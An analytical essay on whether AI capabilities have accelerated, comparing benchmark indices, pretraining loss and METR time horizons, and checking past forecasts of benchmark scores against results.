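If lower loss made models proportionally more capable, benchmark scores should have risen faster in 2026 as well, but the clearest acceleration came in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, and estimated that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by about 40% in October 2024.

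From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 26 points, from 125.8 to 152, while the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and the score rose by only about 7 points. The early scores are imprecise, with an interval of 115 to 133 for GPT-4, but even if GPT-4's score were 133, the gain to GPT-5.2 would be 19 points.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported a more careful test. It fitted eight types of curve to the earlier part of the record, compared each with the next six months of results, and repeated this as more data was added. It covered four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and a programming benchmark called WeirdML.

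Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, fit the first three best. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress will continue in a straight line or keep speeding up.

A jump also makes the date of a break uncertain. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the April break. If scores jump and then rise more steeply, two joined lines often fit best when they meet before the jump. The bend in OpenAI's loss could be misplaced in the same way, so matching a break to a particular event within a month or two is risky.

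WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasized in recent reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a break in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The pattern is better evidence of faster progress on checkable work than of a general acceleration.

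METR found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update. Scores kept rising, but their pace did not change to match the change in how fast loss fell. Epoch AI had measured a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, and Ivanov cites a newer estimate of 16.6. Even if the whole difference between these estimates came from 2026, it would be small next to the sevenfold change for loss.

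### Each company's break

The trend in the best score at each date can hide differences between companies. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its own acceleration. For a while OpenAI's models set nearly every record, so the industry's trend in best scores was largely OpenAI's own.

| Company | Acceleration in capability scores | Acceleration in the fall of loss |
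|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-to-late 2024, about 2× | February 2026, about 4× to 10× |
| Anthropic | Late 2025, about 2× | 2026, less clear |

nostalgebraist stresses that the leading edge did not double in speed twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before 2024. Each company had one break, and each then improved along a roughly straight line. A forecaster who saw only the record scores might mistake Anthropic's break for the second step of an accelerating process. If it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, it was a gain that OpenAI had already made and that neither company can make again in the same way.

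At OpenAI, the two breaks, a fall in loss and a speed-up in scores, were well over a year apart. At Anthropic they were closer together, which is consistent with either a common cause or coincidence. Each company had only one break of each kind, so these dates cannot establish how loss and capability are related.

Measured acceleration also depends somewhat on the choice of index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. If so, a company whose latest gains are in programming would seem to accelerate more on Anthropic's index.

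The indices may even tend to produce straight lines. dprkay notes that people create new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and that developers train models in response to benchmarks. The scores could therefore partly hide a change in how fast the underlying abilities improve. The breaks of 2024 and 2025 show that the indices can detect an acceleration of about twofold, but they could have missed a smaller one in 2026.

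### How well models use extra tokens

On December 5, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR offered a different explanation for the mismatch. Techkoll reports that they published it as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect this skill, while loss does not.

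On this account, a model's score depends on how good its base model is and how much it gains from writing more. OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 would have come mainly from increasing that gain, as developers taught models to reason. In 2026, more of the progress would have come from better base models.

For the total to rise at a steady pace, however, progress from better use of tokens must have slowed just as progress from better base models sped up. Suppose scores rise 14 points a year, and in 2025 better base models supplied 1 of those points and better use of tokens supplied 13. If base models supplied 8 points in 2026, better use of tokens would have to supply only 6. That could happen by chance, or because a company has a limited number of chips and researchers, and moving them from reinforcement learning to pretraining speeds up one while slowing the other.

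Ivanov's result gives the idea some support because open-weight models kept gaining 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, but that figure does not isolate the effect of token use. A direct test would limit all of OpenAI's models to the same small number of output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and faster in 2026. WeirdML's steady trend is only loosely relevant, because the benchmark limits the number of attempts but not how long a model may reason before each one.

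### What a chart against time cannot show

All of these trends are plotted against time. They combine growth in compute with improvements in methods and data, so the slopes cannot show how much each unit of compute changed accuracy or loss. OpenAI has not published the training compute for its 13 models.

GPT-4.5 was larger than other models of its time, and by February 2025 it had already reached a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. It seems to be well ahead of the trend when loss is plotted against time, but it might lie exactly on the curve when loss is plotted against compute, because OpenAI used more compute to train it.

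Some of OpenAI's loss comes from code that no model could predict, and the size of that share is unknown. This adds to the uncertainty, because the share affects how much effective compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76. The table gives rough estimates based on Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents. Those exponents describe general text, so the table is only an illustration.

| Assumed floor of the loss | Reducible loss before and after | Effective compute needed |
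|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.46 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 17× |
| 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 60× |

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute rises about ninefold in the 11 months that this fall takes at the 2026 rate. The published data fit a floor of either 0.3 or 0.6. If the floor is 0.3, the steep fall needs no special explanation, but the small change from 2023 to 2025 does. If the floor is 0.6, something unusual must have happened in 2026, such as a very large training run or a major advance in methods.

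The sevenfold acceleration therefore cannot show that compute has become more productive. The plateau doesn't show that returns to compute had collapsed either, because OpenAI may not have increased its pretraining compute much in those years. The plateau loss of about 0.90 was not close to the limit for this code, and a forecast that the loss would fall no further would have been wrong within months.

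In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, a company that develops coding models, plotted the loss of its own and other companies' base models against training operations. Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the operations. That was roughly half of what GPT-3 took, and it cost around $0.5 million. After a further tenfold increase in compute, Magic's model had a lower loss than any open base model. The chart distinguishes the effect of a better training recipe, measured by the fiftyfold gap, from the effect of scale, measured by the tenfold increase.

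Magic also measures loss in bits per byte. This divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, which removes the tokenizer problem. But the comparison uses private code, and a recipe designed for programming may have a smaller advantage on other text.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument by adding compute to its chart. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the company simply trained larger models after a delay. If they fall below that curve by a constant factor, better methods or data saved compute without changing the gain from the next tenfold increase. If the gap widens as compute grows, the slope has changed, and forecasts based on the older models would be too pessimistic.

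## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts made in advance test whether past rates continue more strictly than a trend fitted to known scores, which can always be adjusted to match them. Most of these forecasts predict the best score at a certain date, not at a certain amount of compute, so faster growth in compute, better methods or both can make them too low.

### The MATH benchmark

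MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems that a model has to solve without a calculator. In August 2021, the best score was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the test, commissioned professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks would be on June 30 of each of the next four years. The table shows the first year's results, from Steinhardt (2022), *AI forecasting one year in*.

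| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside the ranges the forecasters had considered likely. Their software limited how wide a range they could enter, but this explains little of the MATH error. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could enter any range. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

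The record came from Minerva, a family of models Google made by training its PaLM models further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and the largest version produced 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) explains that this voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers but very few right ones. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer gets about 19 votes and the most common wrong one about three.

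A smaller version of Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% with one answer per problem, already more than the forecast. Training it took less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. New data and written reasoning were therefore enough to beat the forecast without more compute than developers had already used by 2021. The rest of the rise, to 50.3%, came from a much larger model combined with voting.

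Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. Still, the forecasters could have allowed for a jump. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, while the MMLU record was slightly above the middle of its range. He had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. On MATH, he attributed about 6 points to a larger, better-trained base model, GPT-4, and about 8 to training it on step-by-step solutions.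 On MMLU, the gain came mainly from scaling.

Other forecasters continued to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on many kinds of question. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record score on MATH would be above 55% in 2024, but it passed that level by June 2023. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, also underestimated progress on MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, so the superforecasters were not simply bad at forecasting.

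### Averages and single tasks

In 2024, David Owen tested a more direct version of the assumption by predicting scores on the BIG-Bench tasks from training compute. To correct for small models trained on extra text, he first converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

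Averaging across tasks reduces forecast errors only to the extent that they are unrelated. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 15 points on each of 25 tasks. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is 3 points. But if a new technique raises every score by 10 points more than expected, averaging does not reduce that 10-point error. Owen's result therefore supports forecasting broad averages from compute while methods stay similar, but gives less support for relying on those forecasts when methods change, as they did with Minerva in mathematics.

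### Forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best models' scores. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and predicted the score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. The first measure was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. The second was PC-1, a single number that captures most of what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common.

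They tested the methods on 38 existing models by repeatedly fitting them to the earlier models and predicting the next group. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct forecast | Through Arena rating | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted performance better than compute in both two-step forecasting methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in AI techniques. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results give little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be a year ahead.

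For their real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Arena rating, since both are public for almost all leading models. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time and an S-shaped curve to how benchmark scores vary with ratings. They applied this method to three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in Python software), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

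They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort goes into getting the best performance from a model. In their low-elicitation tests, models had a few simple tools and could send at most 50 messages. For high elicitation, they added the best results that others had reported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62% with the best public setup.

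The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The best public scores are not a fair test of the low-elicitation forecasts, because developers work hard to achieve those scores. The large error on RE-Bench is harder to interpret for the same reason. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level about a year before their central date, though it had scores for only five of the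 seven tasks.

Almost all the models in their data came from before developers trained models to reason at length, and they had warned that this might make the forecasts too low. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too high because they assumed that a model could eventually score 100%, whereas Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. Together, all the models Epoch AI had tested solved only 87% of the problems, the same share forecast for a single model.

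In a survey of 421 people around the start of 2025, the median forecasts were also too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%) and too low for Cybench (62%). Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. The median forecast for RE-Bench, 1.1, was almost exactly right. Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

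### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend for forecasting agents. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any level of reliability, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures give a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

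When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about 50 minutes. METR also noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) later estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table projects the horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release using doubling times of seven months and four months. The four-month figure is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2024.

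| Model and date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, METR's November 2026 update | 6.6 hours | 31 hours | About 40 hours |

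The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of about six after 21 months, while the four-month forecast was fairly close. The long-run trend therefore gave the worse forecast, although it was based on more years of data. Fithian's finding that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI cannot explain this error, because every horizon in the table is well above 30 minutes.

The later measurements are much less certain than the early ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The low end is still twice the seven-month forecast. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has also changed its tasks twice since the original paper, so the rows in the table are not strictly comparable.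 The first revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), added 73 tasks and removed 15.

In the robustness check from late November, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time barely changed. An error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the published data cannot rule out. The longest tasks would then take a typical expert longer than METR assumed, and horizons would have grown even faster than reported.

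*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to METR's data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. METR prefers a constant doubling time because it fitted the original data better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, but had seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the curve would level off.

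Cotra took the faster trend into account in her next forecast, made in January 2026. The long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year, but she chose 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. By March, she considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. Given the November figure of about 40 hours, the January forecast seems to have been too low, but the March one may turn out too high.

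### Whether the errors lean one way

Some expectations were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, put the SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by the end of that month, when the actual record was about 75%.

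The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, with both measured in log-odds. A value of 2 means progress was twice as fast as predicted on that scale.

| Forecast | Starting score | Predicted | Actual | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 contest | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 3.9 |
| Cybench, 2025 survey | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
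| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 survey | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 survey | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | 64% | 85% | 75% | 0.5 |

The largest underestimates were for tests with low starting scores, where a new technique could let models solve many more problems at once. Both overestimates were for a test on which models already scored well and some of the remaining problems were faulty. A forecaster who extends a recent trend therefore risks predicting too little progress when scores are low and too much when they are already high.

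Published accounts of surprising forecast failures are a biased sample, so questions set in advance are better evidence of whether forecasts tend to be too low or too high. Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey included nine such questions about benchmark scores. Five median or combined forecasts were clearly too low, two were too high and two were almost exact. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least five of the seven clear misses would be too low about 23% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that forecasts tend to be too low, and the misses are not independent, since the same advances in reasoning affected several tests.

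The evidence that forecasts tend to underestimate progress is stronger if we also consider the size of the errors, and the later tournament and the seven-month extrapolation support it too. A plausible reason is that a benchmark record is the best result from any developer using any method, so one successful new idea is enough to beat a forecast, while failed ideas don't lower the record. This does not guarantee fast progress on every ability, as resistance to altered images shows.

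Forecasts about real work may instead overestimate what AI can do. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have measured in their own work. Part of that gap comes from comparing tidy benchmark tasks with messier work, rather than from forecasting error. But someone who uses a benchmark trend to predict what AI will do in a company also has to forecast how much its performance will differ between the two.
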